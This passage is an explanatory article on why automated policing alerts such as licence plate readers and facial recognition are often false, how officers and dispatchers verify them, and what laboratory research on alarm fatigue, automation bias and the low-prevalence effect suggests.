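# False alerts from automated policing systems and how officers verify them

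## How automated alerts reach officers and why so many are false

Automated policing systems scan streets and buildings and send officers an alert, or in American police usage a hit, when they register a match. Licence plate readers look for wanted cars, live facial recognition for wanted people, gunshot detectors for gunfire, and burglar alarms for intruders. Many alerts are false, as when the car isn't stolen, the face belongs to someone else, or the bang was a firework. The main safeguard is verification, in which a person checks the alert before police stop anyone.

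An officer may handle more false alerts than true ones. There is little direct evidence on how this affects the way officers check alerts, and any answer depends on how the systems produce alerts, why alerts go wrong, and who can check one before a stop.

### From a passing car to a patrol car

Plate readers are mounted on poles, gantries and trailers, and on or inside patrol cars. The *License Plate Reader Program Best Practices Guide* (2025), from the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), describes how they read a plate. The system first detects the car. A fixed camera may use a sensor in the road, while a camera on a patrol car searches its own video, up to 60 images a second, for anything that resembles a plate. Software then locates the plate within the image, which AAMVA counts among the hardest steps because bumper stickers and other lettering can look much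 like a plate. Next, the software separates the characters from the background. Infrared light helps because the plate's background reflects it and the characters usually don't. Character recognition software then turns each shape into a letter or digit. Some systems also identify the issuing state.

The result is a short string of text with a time, a place and one or two photographs attached. The software compares the string with a "hot list" of wanted plates and issues an alert if it finds a match. The California State Auditor describes every step from extracting the number to issuing the alert as automatic. An officer with a reader in the car typically gets the name of the list, an infrared picture of the plate and a colour picture of the vehicle.

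In Los Angeles, the alert then appears on the patrol car's computer. It doesn't immediately show why the plate is on the list, so the officers have to look that up. In Roseville, a city in northern California, a dispatcher receives the alert first. In both cities, people handle only a small fraction of what the cameras record. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) counted 210,568,103 plate reads in August and September 2025.

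Live facial recognition also works from a list, called a watchlist, but it doesn't look for an exact match as a plate check does. The system scores how similar a face is to each watchlist picture and sends an alert when a score passes a threshold that the police can adjust. Lowering the threshold catches more people on the watchlist but also flags more people who aren't on it. After an alert, officers near the camera compare the two pictures and decide whether to approach the person. *Terminology* (2022), from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, calls this judgement adjudication.

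Gunshot detectors analyze sounds instead of checking a list. Microphones on roofs and poles pick up a loud bang at slightly different moments, and software uses the differences to estimate where it came from, then classifies the sound. Some services have a reviewer listen to the recording before alerting police. Burglar alarms are even simpler. A door contact or motion sensor trips, and a control panel signals a monitoring company, whose staff may telephone the owner before calling the police. Officers mostly check both kinds of alert by going to the scene. Finding nobody there doesn't prove that nothing happened, so it is harder to tell afterwards whether these alerts were false than whether a plate was misread.

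### Where false alerts come from

Misreads are the most obvious source of false alerts. The software mistakes a B for an 8 or a 6 for a G, and the resulting string is on the hot list. In Española, New Mexico, according to a lawsuit that CBS News reported, a reader mistook the final 2 of a plate for a 7, and police handcuffed a 12-year-old. AAMVA says that differing fonts, half-height characters, registration stickers, plate frames, holograms and background graphics all make characters harder to recognise. Plates are also becoming more varied. In seven states that AAMVA sampled, the number of designs in circulation rose from 1,965 in 2009 to 3,697 in 2024. Software can also get the issuing state wrong, which matters because two states can issue the same characters.

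Misreads can also recur, as one would expect when a fixed camera photographs the same commuter's plate from much the same angle each day. Carscoops (2026) reported internal emails in which engineers at Flock Safety, which supplies Roseville's cameras, worked on recurring accuracy problems.

Better cameras do nothing about stale or faulty records. Here the software reads the plate correctly and the list is wrong. The Brennan Center's *Automatic License Plate Readers* (2020), a white paper from a law and policy institute, gives the example of a driver whose suspended licence has since been reinstated, and the case of a rental car in which police stopped the chair of Oakland's own Privacy Advisory Commission because an old theft entry was still live. How long an entry survives depends on somebody's housekeeping. In Los Angeles, a car in the state database stays there until the agency that entered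 it takes it out. The county sheriff's entries have no automatic expiry, whereas the city police department's own manual entries lapse after three days. Over the two months of the Los Angeles review, officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate reads of cars that turned out not to be stolen. (That is a count of alerts. The review does not give it as a count of drivers stopped.)

Partial matches can produce false alerts even when the system works as its makers intended. In *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) reproduced a writer's account of being arrested by police in a borrowed Range Rover. A Los Angeles dealer had reported the theft of New Jersey plates numbered 34 03 DTM, with the middle digits in small type. The police report left out the small digits, so the hot list entry became 34 DTM. The Range Rover, from the manufacturer's press fleet,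 carried 34 10 DTM. The cameras also missed its small digits, so its plate matched the entry. That week, the same entry was also triggering alerts for four other press cars around Minnesota.

A Flock representative said that the system would have sent the alert even if the extra digits had been full-size. Police departments want an alert whenever the listed characters appear on a plate, even alongside others, because witnesses often remember only part of a plate. Spotting the extra digits was the officer's job. The faulty record, the camera's failure to read the smaller digits and the deliberately loose matching rule all made a false alert more likely, so it's hard to attribute the error to any one of them. CBS News found that mistakes often combine machine errors with human or administrative ones.

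False alerts from face and sound recognition usually come from misclassification. A stranger may resemble a wanted man closely enough to pass the match threshold, or a backfiring engine may sound like a gunshot. Motion sensors can make a similar error when a cat crosses them. An alert can also identify the right car when someone other than the wanted person is driving it. The Brennan Center points out that families and friends share cars, and that people on low incomes do so more.

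### Duplicates, and true alerts that nobody pursues

Duplicate alerts can make a system look less accurate than it is, because they add to the number of alerts without adding arrests. The Los Angeles review began with about 50,180 alerts from in-car cameras, which came down to 5,911 different plates. Much of the difference arose when several patrol cars drove to the same scene and each camera captured the same plate. Patrol cars that have a roof camera as well as an in-car one also show two alerts at once for a single plate, although the review's data didn't include roof camera alerts. A duplicate alert adds to an officer's workload, but it shouldn't be counted as a system error, since the car may well be stolen.

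Officers also let some true alerts go. They may be on their way to something more serious, unable to turn round safely in traffic, or out of the car when the alert sounds. Los Angeles doesn't require them to act even on a correct match. This is hard to study because the software enters "no action taken" whenever an officer selects nothing. The records therefore don't show whether the officer had a good reason not to act, never noticed the alert, or had stopped trusting the alerts.

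### Why an accurate reader can be wrong most of the time

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of passing cars that are wanted.

Suppose 1,000,000 cars pass a set of cameras and 100 of them are wanted. The system flags 90 of the wanted cars and wrongly flags 0.022 percent of the other 999,900, which is about 220 cars. Officers therefore receive about 310 alerts, of which 90 are true, so the system's precision (the share of alerts that are true) is 29 percent. About seven in ten alerts are false, even though the system correctly passes over 99.978 percent of the cars that are not wanted.

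In symbols, if *p* is the share of cars that are wanted, *s* the share of wanted cars that the system catches, and *f* the share of other cars that it wrongly flags, then

precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless *f* is tinier still. Holding *s* and *f* fixed and changing only the traffic gives this:

| Wanted cars per million | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
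|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 220 | 4% |
| 100 | 90 | 220 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 220 | 80% |

The equipment is identical in every row, but an officer working with the first row's traffic would honestly report that it is useless, while one working with the last row's would honestly report that it is pretty good.

Vendors tend to quote a different number. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* compares Flock's claims of 93 to 99 percent accuracy, made at various times, with results from Roseville, where 1,011 of 1,427 alerts were misreads. Both sets of figures can be true if Flock's accuracy is the share of all passing plates that the software reads correctly, because the Roseville figures concern precision, which is calculated from alerts alone.

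In the invented example, a system with 99 percent read accuracy misreads 10,000 of the million plates. Nearly all of those misreads match nothing on the hot list, so they trigger no alert. If misreads caused all 220 false alerts, about one misread in 45 matched a listed plate. At 93 percent accuracy there would be 70,000 misreads, and only about one in 320 would need to match a listed plate to produce the same 220 false alerts. The same precision is therefore possible at either end of Flock's range. The share of misreads that trigger alerts depends on the length of the hot list, how many common plates are one character away from a listed one, and how loose the matching rule is. False alerts caused by stale records don't lower read accuracy, because the software read those plates correctly.

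In the example, *f* would have to fall from 0.022 percent to about 0.009 percent for true and false alerts to be equally common. That would make a large difference to officers but would not show up in an accuracy figure rounded to the nearest percent. The College of Policing's false alert rate for facial recognition can cause the same confusion, because it counts false alerts per passer-by and so corresponds to *f* rather than to the share of alerts that are wrong.

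### Who can check an alert, and the two ways to get it wrong

The Roseville Police Department describes an unusually full set of checks. A dispatcher compares the photograph of the plate with the hot list entry, then asks the agency that made the entry whether it still wants the car. If the photograph appears to match the entry, officers look for the car near where the camera photographed it. An officer who finds it must read the number on the physical plate back to the dispatcher, and may stop the car only if the violation is confirmed and still active. Other departments require fewer checks. In Los Angeles, patrol officers receive the alert directly and, under department policy, should try to verify it before a stop. A stricter Virginia State Police order, reprinted by AAMVA, never allows a stop based on an alert alone and requires troopers to confirm the alert through their communications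 centre.

These checks catch different errors. Looking closely at the plate, in the photograph or on the car ahead, exposes a misread but not a stale record, because a plate with a stale record really is on the list. A call to the agency that made the entry can expose a stale record if the agency's own file is up to date. The call doesn't help with a misread and may do harm, because the agency will correctly say that the plate in the alert is wanted, giving the officer what sounds like confirmation about a car with a different plate. In the Range Rover case, a call about 34 DTM would have come back positive. Comparing the vehicle's make, model and colour with the record takes little effort and catches some errors that checking the plate characters misses. The Brennan Center describes a Colorado case in which a plate reader matched a family's SUV to a stolen motorcycle from another state.

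A person at any of these points can make two errors. One is to accept a false alert. In February 2026, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026), from a legal advocacy group, a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread an SUV's plate and officers held a couple at gunpoint with their six-week-old baby in the back. They realised the mistake several minutes later. The other error is to ignore a true alert, so that a stolen car or a wanted driver goes on down the road. (A wanted car that the cameras never flag is a separate failure, the system's own, and no amount of checking alerts will repair it.)

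Officers who demand more proof before acting accept fewer false alerts but miss more true ones, because some cars drive away while they check. Accepting a false alert also leaves more evidence than wrongly ignoring a true one. It produces a frightened driver, body-camera footage and sometimes a lawsuit, while a wrongly ignored alert usually leaves no record, or only a log entry that looks the same as a decision to answer a more urgent call.

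## Theories of why people stop responding to alerts, or stop checking them

When officers don't respond to true alerts, people often call it alarm fatigue, whether the officers have stopped noticing alerts, stopped believing them or are busy. The term has no settled meaning even in hospital research. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review that aimed to harmonise the definitions, reports that many publications described it only loosely or not at all. The descriptions covered sensory overload, dulled responses and scepticism about the alarms.

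The causes need different remedies. A new alert tone may get the attention of an officer who has stopped noticing the old one, but it won't restore the trust of an officer who has learned that most alerts are wrong, and it won't give a busy officer more time. None of these causes readily explains why an officer would accept a false alert. Psychologists offer two other explanations for that. In the low-prevalence effect, people who check many items miss the kind that rarely occurs. In automation bias, people accept a system's output instead of checking it themselves.

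### Habituation

Habituation means responding less to something because it is repeated. *Habituation to pain*, a review of pain research, quotes the standard definition from *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009): "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation". The definition excludes tired senses and muscles, so an officer who misses alerts because of sore eyes at the end of a night shift hasn't habituated.

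*Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)* lists several features of habituation. A response that has faded through repetition partly returns after a break, but it fades faster after several rounds of repetition and rest. Short gaps between repetitions make it fade quickly, though the fading doesn't last very long, and a weak stimulus loses its effect sooner than a strong one. For police, this suggests that officers' response to a soft chime every few minutes would fade sooner than their response to a loud tone once a shift, and that they would respond better on their first day back from leave.

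The usual explanation of habituation is that the brain forms a model of a stimulus, compares later stimuli with it, and weakens its response when they match. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues stress that this happens without awareness. Asking officers whether they have habituated would therefore reveal little.

Vance and colleagues also tested the idea outside the laboratory. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked phone apps from a store the researchers had built, and saw about five permission warnings each weekday. The students knew they should reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos. The average rejection rate for risky apps fell from 87 to 64 percent. It fell to 55 percent among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76 percent among those whose warnings kept changing.

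Habituation may not account for the whole decline. The apps were safe, so students who ignored a warning came to no harm and may have learned that ignoring warnings was safe. The difference between the groups is better evidence of habituation, because students couldn't tell from a warning's colour or animation whether the app was dangerous. Both groups also started at 87 percent, so it is unlikely that the changing warnings were simply more frightening.

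Habituation alone would make officers respond less as alerts accumulate, even if precision never changed. But it isn't fully distinct from learned distrust. Psychologists have traditionally treated habituation as learning that doesn't link the stimulus to anything else, such as a place or a consequence. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can depend on where it took place, which implies some such link. An officer might therefore stop responding to the alert tone in a patrol car but still respond to it in a control room.

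### Learned distrust

Learned distrust is a judgement about the system's record. An officer who has chased enough misread plates expects another, and so responds less. Unlike habituation, distrust should depend on the system's precision, the share of its alerts that are true. Suppose two officers each receive 20 alerts a shift, and three in ten are true for one and nine in ten for the other. Habituation would reduce both officers' responses at about the same rate, whereas distrust would mostly affect the officer who gets more false alerts.

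Whether officers keep responding to alerts depends on the precision they have experienced themselves, which may be far from the department's average. An officer whose route passes a camera that misreads the same commuter every morning will form a low opinion of the whole system. Experience also varies by chance. If 29 percent of alerts are true and each is independent of the others, 18 percent of new officers will get five false alerts in a row when they start.

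Officers should trust alerts again once they find out that the alerts have improved. But an officer who ignores every alert never learns that the department has cleaned up its hot list, so trust could return long after the improvement. A slow recovery therefore wouldn't show that distrust was the wrong explanation.

A person can also distrust alerts without being tired of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study of hospital staff, one participant said of a records system with no effective alerts, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". Distrust can also be partial. In laboratories, people often respond to a share of alarms that roughly matches the share that are true, which *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* calls probability matching.

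### Overload

Overload means that alerts demand more time or attention than a person has. If each alert takes ten minutes to deal with, 60 alerts take ten hours, and an officer on an eight-hour shift must drop some of them even if every one is true. If overload is the cause, responses should fall as alerts multiply or staffing shrinks, regardless of what share of the alerts are true. Responses should also pick up as soon as the shift goes quiet, because the officer hasn't learned to ignore alerts. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, based on interviews with intensive-care nurses, describes overload as a state that comes and goes with patients' conditions, staffing and the nurse's own health.

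False alerts add to overload because someone has to spend time dismissing them. This makes it hard to tell in practice whether people stop responding because there are too many alerts or because too many are false. For example, when a department adds a long, badly kept list to its plate readers, the number of alerts rises and the share that are correct falls at the same time.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate overload from desensitisation, their word for a response that declines with exposure over time. They reasoned that overload should be treated by reducing work and uninformative alerts, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or making them look new. In the records of 112 primary care clinicians, they found that clinicians were less likely to accept reminders when they received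 more per visit or more repeats, but not when they had more patients. They found no gradual decline in acceptance of new reminders.

That result seems to support the overload theory, but Ancker and colleagues counted repeated alerts as a sign of overload partly because people learn that such alerts are uninformative. Their version of overload therefore includes some of what this account calls learned distrust. The distinction matters for judging officers, because one who drops a plate alert to attend a burglary in progress is setting priorities sensibly and may trust the plate reader completely.

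### The low-prevalence effect

Verification can also get worse as the system improves, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known demonstration, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, and misses rose from 7 percent to 30 percent. For a dispatcher verifying plate alerts, the target is a false alert. A better system produces fewer of these, so the dispatcher should catch a smaller share of them.

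A better system can still produce fewer wrongful stops, even if its checkers miss a larger share of the false alerts. As an illustration, suppose Wolfe's miss rates applied to 1,000 alerts. If half the alerts were false, a checker who missed 7 percent of them would let 35 through. If only 1 percent were false, a checker who missed 30 percent would let 3 through. Anyone who assumed the miss rate would stay at 7 percent would have expected fewer than one.

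Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute the misses to a shift in criterion, meaning that people demand stronger evidence before reporting something they rarely see. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of them to drifting attention. Both could happen in a control room. A dispatcher who has approved 50 correct matches may need to see an obvious mismatch before rejecting the next one, and may also be paying less attention. Experience doesn't seem to prevent the effect, since Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, report that security professionals also fail to detect rare fake identity cards.

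False alerts aren't rare everywhere, however. In the identity-card experiments of *You shall not pass*, participants made more errors on whichever kind of card was rarer, genuine or fake. In the previous section's invented example, seven in ten plate alerts are false, so a checker would be more prone to reject true ones. Where most alerts are true, the same tendency could lead a checker to accept false ones instead.

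### Automation bias, compliance and reliance

The low-prevalence effect could occur even if a colleague, not a machine, picked out the plates to check, whereas automation bias depends on the system having already supplied an answer. An officer who has read the alert may look at a dirty plate and see the 8 given in the alert instead of the B on the plate. An officer who wrote down the plate before reading the alert would avoid this influence.

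Researchers often discuss automation bias together with complacency, which means failing to monitor an automated system closely enough. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of research on both, Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. An officer who drives a patrol car while watching a plate reader is in that situation. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues write that wrong advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. In policing, a false alert is wrong advice, and a stolen car that passes without an alert is missing advice.

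Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when a warning system alerts, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when the system is silent. An officer who relies on a plate reader, for example, stops looking out for stolen cars.

Compliance and reliance can change separately because false alerts give officers a reason to comply less, while missed cars give them a reason to rely less on the reader. Officers on patrol discover false alerts far more readily than missed cars, since a missed car drives past without an alert. An officer could come to ignore most alerts and still assume that there are no stolen cars on the street when the reader is silent. A survey question about whether officers "trust" the reader would obscure this difference, as would a compliance rate that combines true and false alerts. An officer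 who stops every flagged car without verifying the alert would still have perfect compliance.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Main error | What makes it worse | What should reduce it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Ignoring true alerts | Repetition, even at constant precision | A break, or alerts that look or sound different | Steady responses through long repetition |
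| Learned distrust | Ignoring true alerts | Experience of false alerts | Experience of better precision | Equal responses to sources that officers know to be good and bad |
| Overload | Ignoring true alerts or rushing checks | More alerts or fewer staff, even if all alerts are true | Fewer alerts or more time | No difference between busy and quiet shifts |
| Low-prevalence effect | Accepting false alerts when they are rare | Rising precision | More frequent false alerts among those checked | An equal share of false alerts caught whether they are rare or common |
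| Automation bias | Accepting false alerts | Seeing the system's answer before the evidence | Judging the evidence independently first | Equal errors with and without the system's answer |

A falling response rate on its own fits the first three rows of the table, and so does a recovery after some reforms. For example, purging stale records raises precision and also reduces the number of alerts, so a recovery afterward would fit distrust and overload equally well. Telling them apart would require comparing busy and quiet shifts at the same precision, or lists of different quality at the same alert volume.

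### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

Meyer sorts the influences on a person's response to an alert into normative, task and operator factors. Normative factors concern how a person ought to respond, given the odds and the stakes.

Let *p* be precision, *B* the benefit of responding to a true alert, *C* the cost of acting on a false one, and *k* the cost of attending to any alert, such as the time it takes away from other work. Count ignoring an alert as zero. On average, responding yields *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *k*, so it is worthwhile when

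*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C* + *k*.

Moving the terms that contain *p* to one side gives

*p* > (*C* + *k*) / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose that *B* is 10, *C* is 2 and *k* is 1, in any common unit. The threshold is then 3/12, or 25 percent. If the shift gets busier and *k* rises to 2, the threshold becomes 4/12, or 33 percent. An officer whose alerts are right 29 percent of the time should respond to them on the quiet shift and ignore them on the busy one, even if the officer's attention and opinion of the system stay the same.

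The public may put different values into the same formula, because a car's owner gains far more from its return than the officer does. If counting the owner's gain raises *B* to 20, the threshold falls to 4/22, or 18 percent, even on the busy shift. At 29 percent precision, ignoring the alert is then harmful overall, even though it is reasonable for the officer.

A false alert may also do much more harm to other people than to the officer, as when police hold a family at gunpoint. With *B* at 20, *k* at 2 and *C* at 30, the threshold is 32/50, or 64 percent, so nobody should act on an unchecked alert that has a 29 percent chance of being right.

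Verification changes the result because the cost *C* then arises only when a false alert gets past the check. If the check misses a share *m* of false alerts and passes every true one, *mC* replaces *C*:

*p* > (*mC* + *k*) / (*B* + *mC*).

If the stakes stay the same and *k* includes the time spent checking, a check that misses 5 percent of false alerts lowers the precision threshold from 64 percent to 16 percent, so alerts with 29 percent precision become well worth pursuing. If the check misses 20 percent, the threshold is 31 percent, and those alerts are not quite worth pursuing. The care someone takes in checking a photograph can therefore determine whether a poor alert system does more good than harm.

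### The two errors in one set of alerts

Roseville's plate alerts give a sense of scale. This example counts the city's 1,011 misreads as false alerts and assumes the other 416 were true. The error rates below are hypothetical and don't come from Roseville.

A check that misses 5 percent of false alerts lets 51 of them through to officers, compared with 202 if it misses 20 percent. If every true alert also passes, 89 percent of the alerts that reach officers are true at the 5 percent miss rate and 67 percent at the 20 percent rate.

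Now suppose there is no check and an officer copes by following 29 percent of alerts at random, to match the share that are true. The officer misses about 295 of the 416 true alerts and still follows about 295 false ones. Random selection saves work, but the alerts the officer follows are no more likely to be true than before. A real officer would probably do better by picking alerts with clear photographs or serious offences, so the 295 missed alerts illustrate pure matching and are not an estimate of how many officers actually miss.

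### How one department can make both errors

A department can ignore true alerts and accept false ones because its officers don't all see the same alerts. In a hypothetical department, patrol cars have their own readers, while dispatchers screen the alerts from fixed cameras. If only 29 percent of the in-car alerts are true, officers have good reason to distrust them. If the same share of fixed-camera alerts are true and dispatchers miss 5 percent of the false ones, only about 11 percent of the alerts they pass on are false. Officers who seldom see a false alert from dispatch get little practice at spotting one and have good reason to assume that someone has already checked.

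This weakens the second check, which the department may be counting on. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes a face-matching experiment in which participants missed nearly half the mismatches when 10 percent of the pairs were mismatched, a rate close to the 11 percent here. The miss rate may not carry over from faces to plates. But if officers missed half of the 51 false alerts that got past dispatch, about 25 would get past both checks. If officers caught 95 percent, as the dispatchers did, two or three would.

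A single officer can make both errors, because deciding whether to respond to an alert is separate from deciding how closely to check it. On a busy night, an officer might ignore nine alerts while answering other calls, then get a tenth for a car directly ahead and stop it after a glance at the screen. Overload could explain both choices, and automation bias could make the glance seem sufficient. A supervisor who looked only at the response rate of one in ten would probably conclude that the officer distrusts the alerts.

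## Laboratory experiments on unreliable alarms and on checking matches

When an officer doesn't act on a plate alert, nobody may ever learn whether the car was stolen. In laboratory experiments, researchers decide beforehand which alarms are true, so they know whether each response was correct. They can also change how often alarms are wrong while holding everything else constant, which helps to separate explanations that look the same in a department's records. But the experiments are less realistic than police work. Most participants are students, a session lasts about an hour, and a mistake doesn't cause anyone to lose a car or be handcuffed.

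### How people respond to alarms that are often wrong

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described an early series of experiments on what he called the false alarm effect, in which a warning loses credibility after the danger does not occur. He began with a simple threat, then varied the timing of the warnings, the probability of the danger and people's chances of protecting themselves. He reported strong and reliable effects, and he also tried to restore credibility by explaining why an alarm had been false. His participants were afraid for themselves, but a plate alert usually concerns somebody else's car, so fear probably matters less to how an officer responds.

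Later experiments used duller tasks and measured responses more finely. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) varied the precision of a warning and found that people responded more slowly when more of the warnings were false.

People also respond less often to unreliable alarms. In Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, about 90 percent of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10 percent answered all of the alarms or none.

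Matching is usually a poor strategy. Suppose that three in four alarms are true, that nothing distinguishes the true ones, and that both kinds of mistake cost the same. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75 percent of the time, while someone who answers three in four at random is right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 of the time, or 62.5 percent. Unequal costs don't make matching the better strategy, because an officer who applied the cost-benefit threshold from the previous section to a run of identical alerts would answer all of them or none.

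Matching fits learned distrust better than habituation because it depends on how often the alarms are true, and it doesn't fit a careful weighing of consequences. But officers can tell some real alerts from false ones, so a response rate equal to the system's precision is weak evidence that they match.

### False alarms compared with missed ones

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms reduce only people's compliance with an alarm or also their reliance on its silence. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target. At the same time, they watched a deliberately hard-to-read gauge and pressed a key if its value left a safe range. After 20 practice trials, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds. The screen flashed green after each one for a correct answer or red for a wrong one.

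One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. The other two groups had an alarm that was wrong in 32 of the 80 trials, either sounding when nothing had failed or not sounding during a failure.

| Group | True alarms | False alarms | Failures without an alarm | Average response time when the alarm was true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | – | – | 40 | 0.91 seconds (same kind of failure, no alarm) |
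| Perfect alarm | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 seconds |

Students whose alarm gave false alerts took about four times as long to respond to a true alert as students with the perfect alarm. They were also slower than students with no alarm. Students with the miss-prone alarm acted at once when it sounded.

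Dixon and colleagues attribute the delay to students double-checking the gauge. Such a delay is simply a loss when a machine is failing, but police officers need time between the alert and the stop to verify the alert. The checking did some good, as students accepted 93 percent of the true alarms (about 37) and 35 percent of the false ones (about 11). As a result, 77 percent of the alarms they accepted were true, compared with 56 percent of all the alarms they heard.

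Still, students who knew to expect false alarms accepted a third of them, which is a lot. These students scored 2.04 on a standard measure of how well someone tells real failures from normal readings, while those without an alarm scored 3.03 (higher is better). So the alarm left them slower and less able to judge the gauge. Automation bias could explain the poorer judgement, because the alarm gave an answer before the student had worked one out. Distraction could also explain it, because this alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials.

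The delay looks like learned distrust, but the experiment can't separate that from other causes. The experimenters had told the students which kind of error to expect, so some of the distrust came from the instructions. The false-alarm group also heard 72 alarms, while the group with perfect alarms heard 40, so the groups differed in both the number of alarms and their precision. Overload seems the weaker explanation, since no trial had more than one alarm and students had at least 18 seconds to deal with it.

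Even before any alarm had sounded or anything had failed, students in the false-alarm group also steered worse than those with a perfect alarm or no alarm. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded, but they apparently kept looking at the gauge. An earlier eye-tracking study that Dixon and colleagues describe found a similar shift of attention toward the instruments when false alarms were common.

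This complicates the clear division between compliance and reliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole system as error-prone, without distinguishing false alarms from misses. An officer who thought this way might ignore the plate reader's alerts and also keep looking for stolen cars by eye. Continuing to look would be useful, unless it meant glancing at the reader's screen while driving.

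Each group had only eight students, one of whom the experimenters later excluded, and other work suggests the opposite. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of imperfect alerting, found that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. It concluded that miss-prone systems are the ones that hurt performance. The two results needn't conflict. Four false alarms per miss may be tolerable if both are infrequent, whereas Dixon's students heard 32 false alarms in 40 minutes. An officer may not get that many in a shift, and seldom learns whether an ignored alert was correct, let alone within 30 seconds.

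People also keep obeying warnings that carry no information. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but they kept responding to non-valid ones throughout the experiment. This is evidence against the idea that experience of false alerts simply produces distrust. Participants found a useless warning hardest to ignore when the display combined it with the information they had to judge. A plate reader that shows its text right beside the photograph of the plate may therefore make the text harder to disregard.

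### Searching for something rare

Someone who checks an alert may still let a false one through. The best-known experiment on rare targets is *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), in which participants looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background. As described in the previous section, misses rose from 7 to 30 percent when tools were rare. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people who repeatedly answer "no tool" correctly start to give up sooner.

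In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the tool, but only after pressing the wrong key. They repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, half of whom could press another key to reverse their previous answer. The table gives the share of tools that each group missed.

| Searches that contained a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed on first answer, corrections allowed | Missed after corrections |
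|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The low-prevalence effect appeared again at nearly its original size without corrections, but most of it disappeared when corrections were allowed. People were also about a quarter of a second faster on the searches before a miss than on those before a success, as one would expect if they had fallen into a rhythm.

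Fleck and Mitroff's data don't fully support their conclusion that prevalence doesn't affect errors when people can correct them. Misses still rose from 4 to 10 percent, and although the rise wasn't statistically significant, ten people are too few to rule out an effect. Haste doesn't explain all the misses either, since Wolfe's group found that miss rates stayed fairly high when fast answers were penalised. Still, a dispatcher who approves a plate match and notices the wrong digit a second later can correct the mistake more easily if the approval hasn't already gone out over the radio.

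Students paid $15 to look through 1,400 pictures have little reason to be careful, but some professionals show the same effect. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, expert readers missed 30 percent of cancers during clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12 percent of the same cancers in a set where it was common. High stakes evidently didn't prevent this, though the clinic may have differed from the test in other ways. But Fleck and Mitroff cite an earlier radiology study that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

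How often each kind of target appears may matter, as well as how often targets appear overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that turned up more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that turned up less than 0.15 percent of the time. By the same logic, a dispatcher who rejects misread plates every day could be poor at catching an unusual kind of false alert, such as the Range Rover with two extra digits in small type.

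Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, planted extra targets among ordinary searches for a letter T hidden among Ls. People then missed fewer of the real Ts, but planting one letter did little to help them find another. Eye tracking showed that the planted targets drew people's gaze toward similar shapes. The planted targets didn't make people inspect more items or change how much evidence they wanted before reporting a target. So the criterion shift that Caruso and colleagues blame for the low-prevalence effect can't be the only factor, at least in letter searches.

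### Rare mismatches between faces

A dispatcher checking an alert has to compare two things and notice when they differ, so experiments on matching faces are closer to this task than experiments on searching cluttered pictures.

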